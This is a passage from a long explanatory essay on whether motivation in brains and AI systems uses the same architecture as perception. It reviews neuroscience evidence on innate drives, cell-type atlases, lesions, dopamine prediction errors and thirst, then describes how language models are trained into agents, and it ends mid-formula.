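To test the idea, the researchers put a simulated agent on a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and work. Each need grew by 1 at every step up to a limit, and dropped to zero when the agent used the matching room. An agent that stayed in one room earned an average reward of 0.5 per step, and one that alternated between two rooms earned 1. If the limit was high enough, the best of these plans was to tour all four rooms, spending three steps in each. This earned about 3.3 per step because each need had nine steps to build up.

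The team trained 41 networks that received information about their needs, one for each of 41 limits. These networks found the two-room strategy when the limit was low and the tour when it was high. Another 41 networks received the same rewards but no information about their needs. The tour was the best strategy in three quarters of those runs, but only one network found it. In another run, the researchers let a fourth need, which they labelled smoking, grow to 10 while the others stopped at 1. That network learned to wait in another room for five steps before going to smoke.

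This shows that an ordinary network can act on changing wants if something else keeps track of them. But the model doesn't fully explain the rats' behavior. The networks experienced many levels of need during training, so they could learn what each level implied. If a network had been trained only at m = −1, nothing in its training would lead it to respond correctly at m = +1. Robinson and Berridge's rats had also experienced only one level of need, yet they responded correctly the first time it changed.

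Something about salt must therefore be innate. Byrnes, who uses this experiment as an example, says that when the lever appears, the rat's valence predictor has learned to predict something bad and its salt predictor has learned to predict salt. The steering subsystem has an inborn rule that salt is good when sodium is low, and it overrides the valence estimate. The formula gives the same answer if evolution built in the multiplication instead of leaving the network to learn it. Either way, the rat needs to predict what is coming separately from whether it is good.

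Shuvaev and colleagues also compared their model with the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in motivation. They trained three mice to associate tones with a large or small drop of water, a large or small puff of air, or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, so a mouse could tell which kind of outcome to expect. The team recorded 149 neurons that responded to the task. One large group was active for good outcomes, another was active for bad ones, and some neurons had mixed responses.

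An artificial network with 40 recurrent units, trained on a similar task, developed the same two groups. Units in the same group excited each other and inhibited units in the other group. The researchers think this arrangement maintains an expectation between the tone and the outcome, and they predict similar wiring in the ventral pallidum.

The match is interesting but loose. Any network that has to keep track of good and bad outcomes might well divide its units this way, and the recordings did not show how the mouse neurons were connected. The task also did not involve salt or any change in how much the mice valued the same substance. If anything, the result slightly favors the biologist, because Marblestone includes the pallidum among the regions that contribute to steering, yet a general-purpose network produced similar responses just by learning to predict reward.

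### Wanting what the genes can't point to

Evolution can easily make rats value salt, because the nerves that carry its taste follow the same routes in every rat. People also value friendship, fairness and the good opinion of colleagues, which no sensory receptor detects. How could genes make someone value a concept that the brain has yet to learn?

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that the genome mostly can't specify values directly. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI that values trees. The engineer could in theory reward the AI according to how many trees its world model contains. But before training, no one knows which parts of the network will represent trees, so no one can write the code that counts them. Similarly, genes help build the whole brain, but they can't specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks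 about death and at no other time.

Turner concludes that genes also can't directly detect that someone is thinking about family, cheating on a partner or dealing with a person of higher status. But they can attach rewards to raw sensations. For instance, a simple detector for cute faces would be possible because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place.

One solution would be for concepts to form in predictable places too. Edges might always be represented in one part of the cortex, shapes in the next, and people somewhere further along. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept "person", people born blind would lack that concern, but they don't.

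Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the same puzzle in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He could easily see how evolution made us like a smell, which is a response to a chemical, but he found it mysterious that evolution made us care about our social standing, which the brain has to do a lot of work to determine. He had rejected the explanation that evolution marks a location in the brain and rewards activity there, because children who lose half of their brain to surgery can develop the missing functions in the other half, and he had no other explanation to offer.

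Turner didn't think he had a proof. He first guessed that there was about a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He raised this to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% after reading older criticism of the concept of innate behaviour.

Byrnes's predictors offer a solution that accepts nearly all of Turner's argument. The genes provide a fixed signal and a learning system that picks out whatever activity in the cortex predicts it, so they never have to locate the concept themselves. The predictor for sweet taste found the child's concept of cake this way. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes an embarrassing mistake in front of someone whose work they admire. The steering subsystem has no representation of scientists or admiration. But if similar situations have led to its signals for social pain before,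 a predictor can learn that this one is likely to as well.

This view is weakest in explaining what triggers the first signal. Sugar on the tongue reliably triggers the signal for sweetness, which gives the predictor good training data. It is much less clear what would trigger a signal for losing someone's respect in a child who doesn't yet understand respect. A reader of Turner's post suggested that evolution uses rough proxies, and Turner replied that he got stuck whenever he tried to name one. For example, it is unclear what simple cue would match "someone is cheating me" well enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

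Readers offered some candidates, and Cannell, who wrote the universal learning machine essay, calls the general method proxy matching. A newly hatched chick, for example, has a crude innate detector for large things that move and stay nearby. This normally picks out its mother, and a more exact learned representation of her then takes over. If a person or a glider turns up at the right time, the chick follows that instead. The mistake is good evidence for the theory, because a chick with an innate concept of its mother wouldn't make it. Cannell thinks empathy could start the same way, from outward signs of emotion such as facial expressions, tone of voice and pupil size.

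Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can sense directly, so it doesn't require genes to reach a learned concept. That is true, but it seems to grant Cannell most of what he needs. If the chick ends up valuing its own mother, identified far more precisely than its genes could specify, then evolution has achieved the result without the access to learned concepts that Turner says it lacks.

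A chain of proxies, each helping the infant learn the next, might get further. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which an infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The thing that causes the movement is usually a hand, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a learner that can find hands and faces can work out where someone is looking. That helps a child attend to the same things as an adult, though this is still a long way from fairness.

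Jan Kulveit, another reader, thought that Turner had started in the wrong place. Evolution built systems for regulating bodies long before brains that learn, and many organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. Evolution could later connect the cortex to those older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict the racing heart and the stress hormones, so its concept of a man with a knife is tied to fear from the beginning. Turner reasonably asked for evidence that this gives genes any influence over abstract concepts. Kulveit's suggestion is close to Byrnes's, since both connect new concepts to old signals by having the learner predict the signals.

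People's values are also partly heritable, and *The heritability of human values* uses this finding from behaviour genetics to argue against Turner's view. Heritability doesn't require a gene for each value, though. If a gene makes sweet things taste slightly better, a love of cake will run in families, even though no gene contains any information about cake. A commenter on that post guessed that our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. On that estimate, nearly all the detail comes from learning.

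Thousands of lines is still a lot of specific design, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much there is. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive for social status. Cannell thinks infants start with a general drive to gain control over their surroundings, discover that their parents' opinions affect what they get, and so learn to care about status. If Cannell is right, Sutskever's puzzle is easier than it looks, because evolution didn't have to specify social status.

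### An evaluator that evolved

Innate circuits can't learn what is good for an animal during its life, so natural selection has to set them. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated this process to find out whether a learner could manage with no feedback except natural selection.

Their agents lived in an artificial world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network converted what the agent sensed into a single number for how good the situation was. Its weights came from the agent's genes and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do. Genes set only its starting weights, which learning then changed. The agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar circumstances if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if the evaluation fell.

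The agents were not told that plants were good. An agent whose evaluation network happened to score plants highly would learn to approach them, eat more and leave more offspring. One that scored carnivores highly would learn to approach them too, which put it in danger. Selection could therefore improve the agents' goals over generations, while learning improved how each agent pursued them.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced more populations that survived to the end of the simulation than either did alone. This supports the division of labour that Byrnes proposes, though in a very simple world. The result also bears on the engineer's tendency to conflate having a separate source of values with building it from special components. The agents' source of values was separate in that genes fixed its weights and its output trained the network that acted, but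 both networks were made of the same kind of units. So the simulation gives no reason to think that a source of values needs special components, even if the hypothalamus happens to have them.

The researchers let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. At first the agents depended on learning. Later generations increasingly inherited action networks that already produced the right behaviour, an example of the Baldwin effect, in which selection gradually makes a useful learned behaviour inborn. This had a side effect that the researchers called shielding. An agent born with the habit of fleeing carnivores no longer needed an evaluation network that scored carnivores as bad, so mutations could spoil that part of the network without harming the agent much. Agents could then behave sensibly while carrying values that would have got them killed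 if they had needed to learn from them.

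## Evidence from brains: cell types, lesions, dopamine and brain-wide recordings

Ackley and Littman's simulation showed that evolution could produce a learner with a separate source of values. Biologists have collected much more evidence on whether it did so in animals since Alexander wrote in 2016. They have sorted millions of brain cells into types, recorded from hundreds of brain areas during a single task, and found that dopamine neurons respond to more than reward. Some of the most useful evidence is much older and comes from animals that have lost part of the brain.

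### Counting kinds of cell

Alexander's biologist relied on brain cells being much alike. Researchers can now check this by reading a cell's RNA, which shows which genes the cell is using. Software clusters cells with similar patterns of gene use, and researchers treat each cluster as a provisional cell type.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, mapped the cell types of the whole mouse brain. They read RNA from about 7 million cells, kept the roughly 4 million with good data, and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. They then located each cluster by detecting selected genes in thin slices of brain.

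The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters, even though the team sampled far more cells from the cortex and related structures such as the hippocampus. The excitatory neurons of the cortex and those related structures fell into 517 clusters, compared with 1,431 for the excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain combined.

Cortical cell types tend to be very distinct from one another and to recur over wide areas, so a single cortical area contains a rich mixture. Types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are more closely related, but each usually occupies a small area. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain handle survival, including feeding and reproduction, with many dedicated cell types that evolution has changed little. Their data on genes and locations can't confirm this hypothesis about function.

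The human brain has a similar pattern. Kimberly Siletti and her team sequenced RNA from more than 3 million cells at 106 sites in the brains of three men, as Scientific American reported. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* groups the cells into 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters. One very mixed group of neurons, found mainly in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, made up about 9% of the cells but more than a third of the subclusters. Siletti told Axios, in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), that the number of types in the brainstem had surprised her team a bit.

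Results from within the cortex better support Mountcastle's idea of a repeated circuit. A separate study, described by the Allen Institute, found the same 24 broad kinds of cell in all eight areas of human cortex it sampled. The proportions varied, and the primary visual cortex had unusual cells of its own. Ed Lein, who worked on the study, told The Transmitter, in *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed*, that the primate brain is "wildly specialized" for visual input. Alexander's comparison with image recognisers therefore depends on the least typical of the eight areas.

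A later atlas, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025), analysed 433,369 cell nuclei and found 452 cell types. It compared 413 human clusters of neurons with 320 from mice and found no mouse match for 131 (32%) of the human ones. Some of the mismatch arose because the two data sets covered slightly different areas, but even in a well-sampled middle part of the hypothalamus, 30 of 91 human clusters had no match. This suggests that evolution has kept changing the hypothalamus since humans and mice diverged, although a new cell type doesn't necessarily mean a new desire.

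The atlases contradict the biologist's premise if it means that the same cell types occur throughout the brain. They also fit Byrnes's account of an innate steering subsystem quite well. Wiring a specific circuit genetically, without learning, requires some way to distinguish its cells, and differences in gene expression could provide the labels. A general learning system can work with fewer labels because experience settles most of the details.

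But we can't work out how many computations a region performs by counting its cell types. The count depends partly on where researchers stop dividing, which is why the same human data can be divided into either 461 types or 3,313. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. Genes also affect many things besides computation, so two neurons that add up their inputs in exactly the same way would count as different types if they released different hormones. Two identical neurons can also do different jobs if they have different connections, as the units of an artificial network do.

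An experiment on young zebrafish shows that the connection between a neuron's type and its function can be loose. Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025), in *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, studied the optic tectum, the fish's equivalent of the superior colliculus. They divided its neurons into 66 types by gene expression. They recorded activity while the fish watched moving dots, moving stripes and an expanding black disc, then stained the brains to identify the types of 1,304 of the recorded neurons. For six of the nine type markers they tested, neurons that shared the marker responded more like one another than like other neurons. But every type contained neurons with varied responses, and none of the 17 response patterns they identified belonged to one type alone. A neuron's function also depended on its position in the tectum.

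Gene expression is more closely tied to function in the mouse visual cortex. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, found that a single dimension of gene expression predicted how the activity of inhibitory neurons varied with the state of the brain. How well gene expression predicts function therefore varies from one circuit to another. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, have begun to combine mouse cells' genes, shapes and electrical behaviour in one map, which should be a better guide to function than genes alone. For now, the atlases are strong evidence about the brain's components but only suggestive about what those components compute.

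### Appetite without a cortex

Rats can still eat and mate after their neocortex is removed, which would be surprising if motivation came from the cortex's general machinery. *An analysis of feeding and sensorimotor abilities of rats after decortication* (1981), by Ian Whishaw, Timothy Schallert and Bryan Kolb, describes rats that could still feed themselves, although they were clumsy with their tongues and paws. In a 1985 study, Whishaw and Kolb found that decorticate males could also mate, though their female partners did much to regulate the encounters.

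The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker brought many such results together in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). Rats without a cortex groom, swim, play and defend themselves, and an observer might not notice at first that anything is missing. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups, though less capably than other rats. Decorticate rats also do as well as intact ones on some tests of learning.

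Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. He spent a week with five families and saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and show preferences for familiar people and tunes. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rats, because the children often have remnants of cortex and an affectionate observer may read too much into a smile. Merker was arguing that the children are conscious, which is harder to establish than that they have likes and dislikes.

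Some learning from reward can survive even more damage. In 1973 Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed most of the forebrain of rats, including the cortex and much of the basal ganglia, and electrically stimulated the hypothalamus whenever a rat made a particular movement. The rats learned to repeat simple movements, such as raising the head. So the brain can use a reward signal to change behaviour without any cortex, at least when the behaviour is very simple.

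The brainstem alone can tell good tastes from bad and stop a meal at the right time, but seeking food and learning from its after-effects depend on structures further forward. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed this in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* (1978) by cutting the connection between the brainstem and everything in front of it, including the hypothalamus. The rats still swallowed sugary liquid placed in their mouths and rejected it once they were full. But they never looked for food, and the researchers had to feed them by tube. They also failed to learn to avoid a taste that had preceded illness, which intact rats learn readily.

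These experiments count against the view that only the cortex produces motivation. They don't show that motivation can exist without perception, because a decorticate rat still perceives. Merker recounts a 1966 experiment in which James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain. The cat then ignored everything on the opposite side of its visual field. When Sprague also damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cat began to turn towards objects there again. The midbrain could process visual information well enough for this all along, but the first operation had upset the balance between its two halves. Lower structures therefore have some perception of their own, as Byrnes's account requires.

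### Perception without the will to act

Some damage leaves perception largely intact while removing the urge to act. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at first, but then they moved little, stopped eating and drinking, and starved at about four weeks old, even with food close by. An injection of L-dopa, which the body converts to dopamine, made them active and hungry for several hours.

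These mice may have been unable to move, as people with severe Parkinson's disease often are. Palmiter addressed this objection in a 2008 review, *Dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum is essential for motivated behaviors*. Mice without dopamine still prefer sugar water to plain water. In one experiment, researchers gave them caffeine to get them moving in a maze where one arm contained food. When the mice later received L-dopa, they went straight to that arm, which showed that they had learned where the food was. They could perceive, learn and apparently feel pleasure, but they would not pursue food. Restoring dopamine only to the dorsal striatum, part of the basal ganglia, was enough to make them eat. Because this region also controls movement, the experiments don't fully separate wanting to act from being able to start.

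A much smaller group of cells can have a similar effect on one desire. Serge Luquet, Palmiter and colleagues killed the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, which promote hunger, in mice (*NPY/AgRP neurons are essential for feeding in adult mice but can be ablated in neonates*, 2005). Adult mice stopped eating within days, but mice that lost the neurons just after birth went on to eat almost normally. Tadross and colleagues found what is probably the equivalent cell type in people. The adult result is close to the engineer's picture of a specific part that supplies a specific want, although the newborn result shows that a young brain can develop another way to produce the same drive.

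In people, however, the cortex also contributes to motivation. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman whose stroke had damaged the cingulate cortex and nearby tissue on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. She developed a condition called akinetic mutism, in which she lay in bed with her eyes open, followed people with her gaze and hardly spoke. After she recovered, she said she had understood conversations but had "nothing to say".

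That is a single case, and the damage from a stroke doesn't follow the boundaries between brain areas. But Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported something like the opposite effect in *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation of the human cingulate gyrus* (2013), when they stimulated a nearby part of the cingulate in two people who had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy. Both reported feeling that a challenge was coming and that they were determined to get through it. Sham stimulation produced no such feeling.

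The biologist can cite these cases because they show a piece of cortex that serves motivation. On the intermediate view, they show a learned system that turns drives into plans and sustains effort. Neither case shows where the drives come from, since damage to such a system could leave a person with akinetic mutism inactive whether or not the drives were intact.

### What makes dopamine neurons fire

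Most accounts of reward learning in the brain go back to *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal and not to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The paper showed that the reward prediction error, r + γV(next) − V(now), behaves the same way in all three cases.

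According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, if a reward comes late, dopamine neurons fire less at the time it was expected and more when it arrives. The signal is also lopsided. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so it has less room to signal that a reward is worse than expected than that it is better. Averages can also hide differences between neurons. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that, of 44 dopamine neurons recorded in ordinary rats, only 13 changed their firing significantly when reward was better than expected, and only 7 when it was worse.

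Dopamine neurons also respond to unexpected sensory features of a reward, which makes it harder for the engineer to treat dopamine as a separate channel for reward. In *Dopamine neurons respond to errors in the prediction of sensory features of expected rewards* (2017), Yuji Takahashi and colleagues gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally. Sometimes the researchers changed the amount, and sometimes only the flavour. Dopamine neurons that responded to a larger reward also responded to the unexpected flavour.

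A single reward error can't easily explain this. Suppose a rat expects three drops of chocolate milk and gets three equally good drops of vanilla. The reward error is 3 − 3 = 0, so dopamine neurons that signalled only this error should not respond to the switch. But the rat got 3 fewer drops of chocolate than predicted and 3 more of vanilla, so a learner that predicted flavour as well as value would have two errors to correct.

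For such errors to be useful for learning, the rest of the brain needs information about what was wrong with the prediction, which a simple burst doesn't contain. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found that they could tell which flavour had been mispredicted from the pattern of firing across a small group of the rats' dopamine neurons, although this wasn't obvious from any individual neuron.

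Flavours of milk are still rewards, so the neurons might respond to sensory details only when something valuable is involved. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, using sensory preconditioning. Rats first learn that one neutral cue, such as a tone, comes before another. Only later does the second cue come with a reward. The team measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. It correlated with errors in predicting the cues in the first stage, when the cues had no value, and with errors in predicting reward in the later stage.

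A third kind of error concerns the animal's own actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one side for high sounds and to the other for low ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the part furthest back, followed the difference between the action a mouse took and the action it was likely to take:

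action prediction error = action taken − action predicted

If the system gives a left turn a probability of 0.6 after a certain sound and the mouse turns left, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A learner that corrects half the error raises the probability to 0.8, and another left turn raises it to 0.9. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule strengthens whatever the mouse keeps doing, including bad habits. Greenstreet and colleagues found that action errors alone could not support learning from reward. The mice also needed the ordinary reward error to find the right response, and the action error then helped make it a stable habit.

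The rule resembles the first stage of AlphaGo's training, in which the network learned to predict experts' moves. The mouse copies its own past behaviour rather than an expert's, so the rule is useful only if something else has already made that behaviour worth copying.

### The dispute about dopamine

Researchers disagree about whether these results show a general prediction error or only a reward error. One value-based explanation is that animals can infer the value of something they have never seen paired with reward. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, dopamine neurons respond to the first cue in the last stage of sensory preconditioning because the animal can reason from that cue to the second, and from the second to the reward. This explains the final test well, but it doesn't explain dopamine in the first stage of Costa and colleagues'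 experiment, when there was no reward to infer.

A defender of the reward error could appeal to novelty there. An unexpected cue or flavour may be worth investigating, so the brain might treat it as slightly rewarding in itself. This explanation is hard to rule out, but it's a little too convenient, since a theorist could describe any surprise as a reward for curiosity. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) discusses another possibility, that some dopamine activity signals the size of an error but not whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

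In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues dispute the standard account that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. They argue that dopamine marks events that matter, so that the animal can look back for what caused them. Their account fitted several of their experimental results that the standard one did not, though many researchers still prefer the standard account.

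The evidence is now strong enough to reject the idea that dopamine neurons carry only a reward error, but it doesn't show that one signal serves both perception and motivation. Dopamine neurons vary and connect to different places, and the tail of the striatum appears to receive a different error from the one that guides reward learning. Perception and motivation could therefore both use dopamine without being the same process.

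The findings favour the biologist on the learning rule, because in all three cases the brain seems to subtract a prediction from an outcome and learn from the difference. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* also supports the view that perception supplies much of the reward system's information. But reward differs from the other two cases, because the outcome for a flavour or a movement is just what happened, while for reward something still has to determine how good it was.

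### Thirst everywhere at once

A thirsty mouse licks at the spout when it smells an odour that signals water, but ignores the odour once it has drunk its fill. William Allen and colleagues looked for this difference across the brain in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019). They recorded from about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions in 21 mice as the mice worked for water and gradually became sated.

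In a thirsty mouse, the odour set off activity that spread rapidly through most of the brain. In a sated mouse, the odour still caused a response, but it did not spread in the same way. Even before the odour arrived, a pattern of activity across many regions varied with how thirsty the mouse was. Thirst therefore affected regions that also handle sensation and movement, not just a separate set of regions for motivation.

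The researchers then used light to switch on a small group of thirst-sensing neurons in sated mice. Activity across the brain returned to a state close to its earlier, thirsty one, and the mice resumed licking for water. Because a few cells could trigger such widespread activity, finding a thirst signal in a brain region doesn't show that the region itself detects the need for water.

Specialised structures, including the hypothalamus, detect dehydration. *From Thirst to Satiety* describes tracing studies in rodents which found that signals from these structures pass through the thalamus to the insula and the cingulate cortex. Evidence from people is compatible with this but less direct. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* used brain scans to argue that a small structure called the median preoptic nucleus detects the need for water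 first and that several large networks then shape the intention to drink. Scans can show that activity in these regions is related, but a statistical model of the order can't prove that activity in one region caused activity in the next. The experiment with light is better evidence because the researchers changed the cause themselves.

### Decisions across 279 areas

The largest recording project so far studied a decision rather than a need. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, trained mice in 12 laboratories to do the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a sweet drink. For long stretches the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so even when it was too faint to see, a mouse could do better than chance by remembering which side had been more common lately.

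*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 621,733 units from 699 probes. About 75,000 of these units passed strict tests for being single, well-isolated neurons. The data cover 279 brain areas in 139 mice (*Inpainting the Neural Picture*).

Information about the patch appeared first, and briefly, in the classical visual areas, then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread. A companion study led by Charles Findling found activity reflecting which side the mice expected to be more likely in at least a fifth of the regions it analysed, including early visual ones. A mouse's visual system therefore holds some information about what the mouse expects and is about to do,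 as well as what it sees.

Widespread signals are very strong evidence for the biologist's view that the brain doesn't keep perception and action separate, but they could have a more mundane explanation. When an animal moves, its eyes, whiskers and posture change, and its brain may send copies of movement commands to sensory areas so that those areas can account for the movement's effects. Activity there would then predict the movement without helping to choose it.

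The same thing happens in much simpler brains. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* notes that switching on small groups of neurons can make a fly court, fight or lay eggs, yet when a fly walks, activity spreads far beyond the neurons needed for walking. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* describes similar brain-wide activity related to movement in worms, fish and mice, including in areas researchers had considered sensory.

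Researchers have to interfere with signals to find out which ones matter. Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues did this in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (2021), using a very similar wheel task. They found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex. When they used light to silence one small spot at a time, the mice's choices shifted only if the spot was in the visual cortex or one frontal area. Much of the cortex had information about the movement but apparently did not affect the decision. No one has yet done the same for hundreds of areas, including those deep in the brain, so the 2025 map still mostly shows where signals appear.

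The task also can't show where the value of the drink came from. The researchers varied what each mouse saw and expected, but every mouse wanted the reward on every trial, at least until it had drunk enough. Allen's team varied how much the mice wanted the reward, so their smaller study is more informative about motivation.

### What perception and motivation share

The brain evidence gives a different answer for each of the four things that "the same architecture" might mean.

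Perception and motivation share components only in a broad sense. Both use neurons that excite or inhibit one another, and the areas of the cortex contain much the same cell types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many more types of their own. We don't know how much those types differ in what they compute.

The wiring is similar across the cortex, which helps to explain how the cingulate could serve motivation while other areas serve sight. The important difference in wiring is between the cortex and older structures, and both do some perceiving and some motivating. The rats without a cortex could still feed, mate and defend themselves, and the midbrain can guide an animal by sight, so neither motivation nor perception always needs the cortical plan.

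Evidence since 2016 has strengthened the biologist's argument about the learning rule. Dopamine seems to help animals learn about neutral cues, their own habits and rewards, each time through a prediction error, so wanting doesn't seem to need a special learning rule. But these experiments don't show how the visual cortex learns to recognise shapes, and other parts of the brain may use different rules.

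The engineer's case is strongest on the source of the training signal. Activating a few thirst-sensing cells can return a sated mouse's brain to a thirsty state, and an adult mouse that loses its AgRP neurons stops eating. Those cells respond to the condition of the body, and their signals give water and food their value. Rats will also learn to repeat a movement for hypothalamic stimulation after losing most of the forebrain, so the reward doesn't have to come from the cortex. For bodily needs, the evidence favours a separate source whose effects spread through shared machinery. There is much less evidence of such a source for wants such as friendship or status, because no one has found cells that drive a desire for respect in the way the thirst neurons drive a desire for water.

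## Evidence from AI: turning networks that predict into networks that act

AI engineers can record every change they make when turning a network that only predicts into an agent that repairs software, whereas no one can replay evolution to see what it added to a perceiving brain to make it want things. A few engineers publish these records. The companies with the strongest models don't disclose their architectures, so the best records come from open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that these models trail the strongest ones by only about three to six months on the hardest agent benchmarks.

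One of the fullest records is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team released six models along with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has about 375 billion weights in 61 layers. Like most language models, it is a transformer, a network in which each layer updates the numbers that represent each token, partly by using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

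The usual steps from predictor to agent change the data and the training signal but keep the layers:

| Step | What the model works from | Training signal | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific papers | Error in predicting the next token | Fixed at the start |
| Mid-training | Longer documents, records of agents at work | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Demonstrations of tasks done well | Same | Same |
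| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | A score for each attempt | Same |
| Use as an agent | Instructions, tool results, saved notes | None, since the weights stay fixed | Same, inside a loop |

The order varies. The K2 Team, for instance, did most of their fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

### Predictions that are already actions

Much of a language model's training text records people doing things. A programmer's terminal log, for example, alternates between commands and the computer's output. A network that has learned to predict such logs will produce a plausible command wherever one belongs. A program can turn that prediction into an action by running the command and adding its output to the log.

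In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well six base models, which have had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining, could fix real software bugs. Each model received a log containing the first three steps of another model's attempt, then continued it for up to 30 steps while a program ran its commands. A model got one hint if it tried to submit without editing anything or kept repeating itself. In one of the two harnesses, the best base model fixed the bug in 39% of attempts and the worst in 4%.

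*Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that base models score close to zero on the same benchmark, even with several attempts, because they can't operate the usual harnesses. The two results are compatible because an ordinary harness requires replies in a format that a base model has never learned to use, whereas Qin and colleagues supplied a format and an example of it. The borrowed steps may also have helped by showing where the relevant files were, although the researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution.

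Developers now put records of AI agents into pretraining, however, so a base model of 2026 may not be a pure predictor of ordinary text. Qin and colleagues' own model fixed 10% of the bugs before it had seen any such records and 27% after the next stage of training, which added them. That stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so the records may not explain the whole improvement. The model could already use its tools before that stage, when 97% of its tool calls were valid, but afterward it more often edited files and tested the result without being prompted.

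The 10% figure is the better estimate of what prediction alone can provide, though even the model behind it had trained on some questions and instructions. The model gained this modest ability without reward or any new part.

### Examples and scores

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same learning rule as pretraining. Developers collect records of tasks done well and train the model to predict them, much as AlphaGo's makers first trained it to predict expert moves. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes using this method to turn Qwen3-32B, an existing language model, into an agent. The agent had the highest average score on seven benchmarks among open-data models of its size or smaller. The largest training set had 100,000 records. The team didn't try other model families, so we can't tell how much of the result came from Qwen's original training.

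Reinforcement learning also needs something to score the model's attempts, and developers can make the scorer out of another language model. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and gave it a single number as its output. People compared pairs of replies, and training adjusted the numbers to fit their choices:

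p(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies score 2 and 1, people should prefer the first 73% of the time. Almost the same network can either write text or evaluate it, which is good evidence for the biologist. But the engineer would point out that the network learned from people's choices what counts as good. Before that, it had no preference between the replies.

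Developers have often then trained the model to maximise

expected score − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

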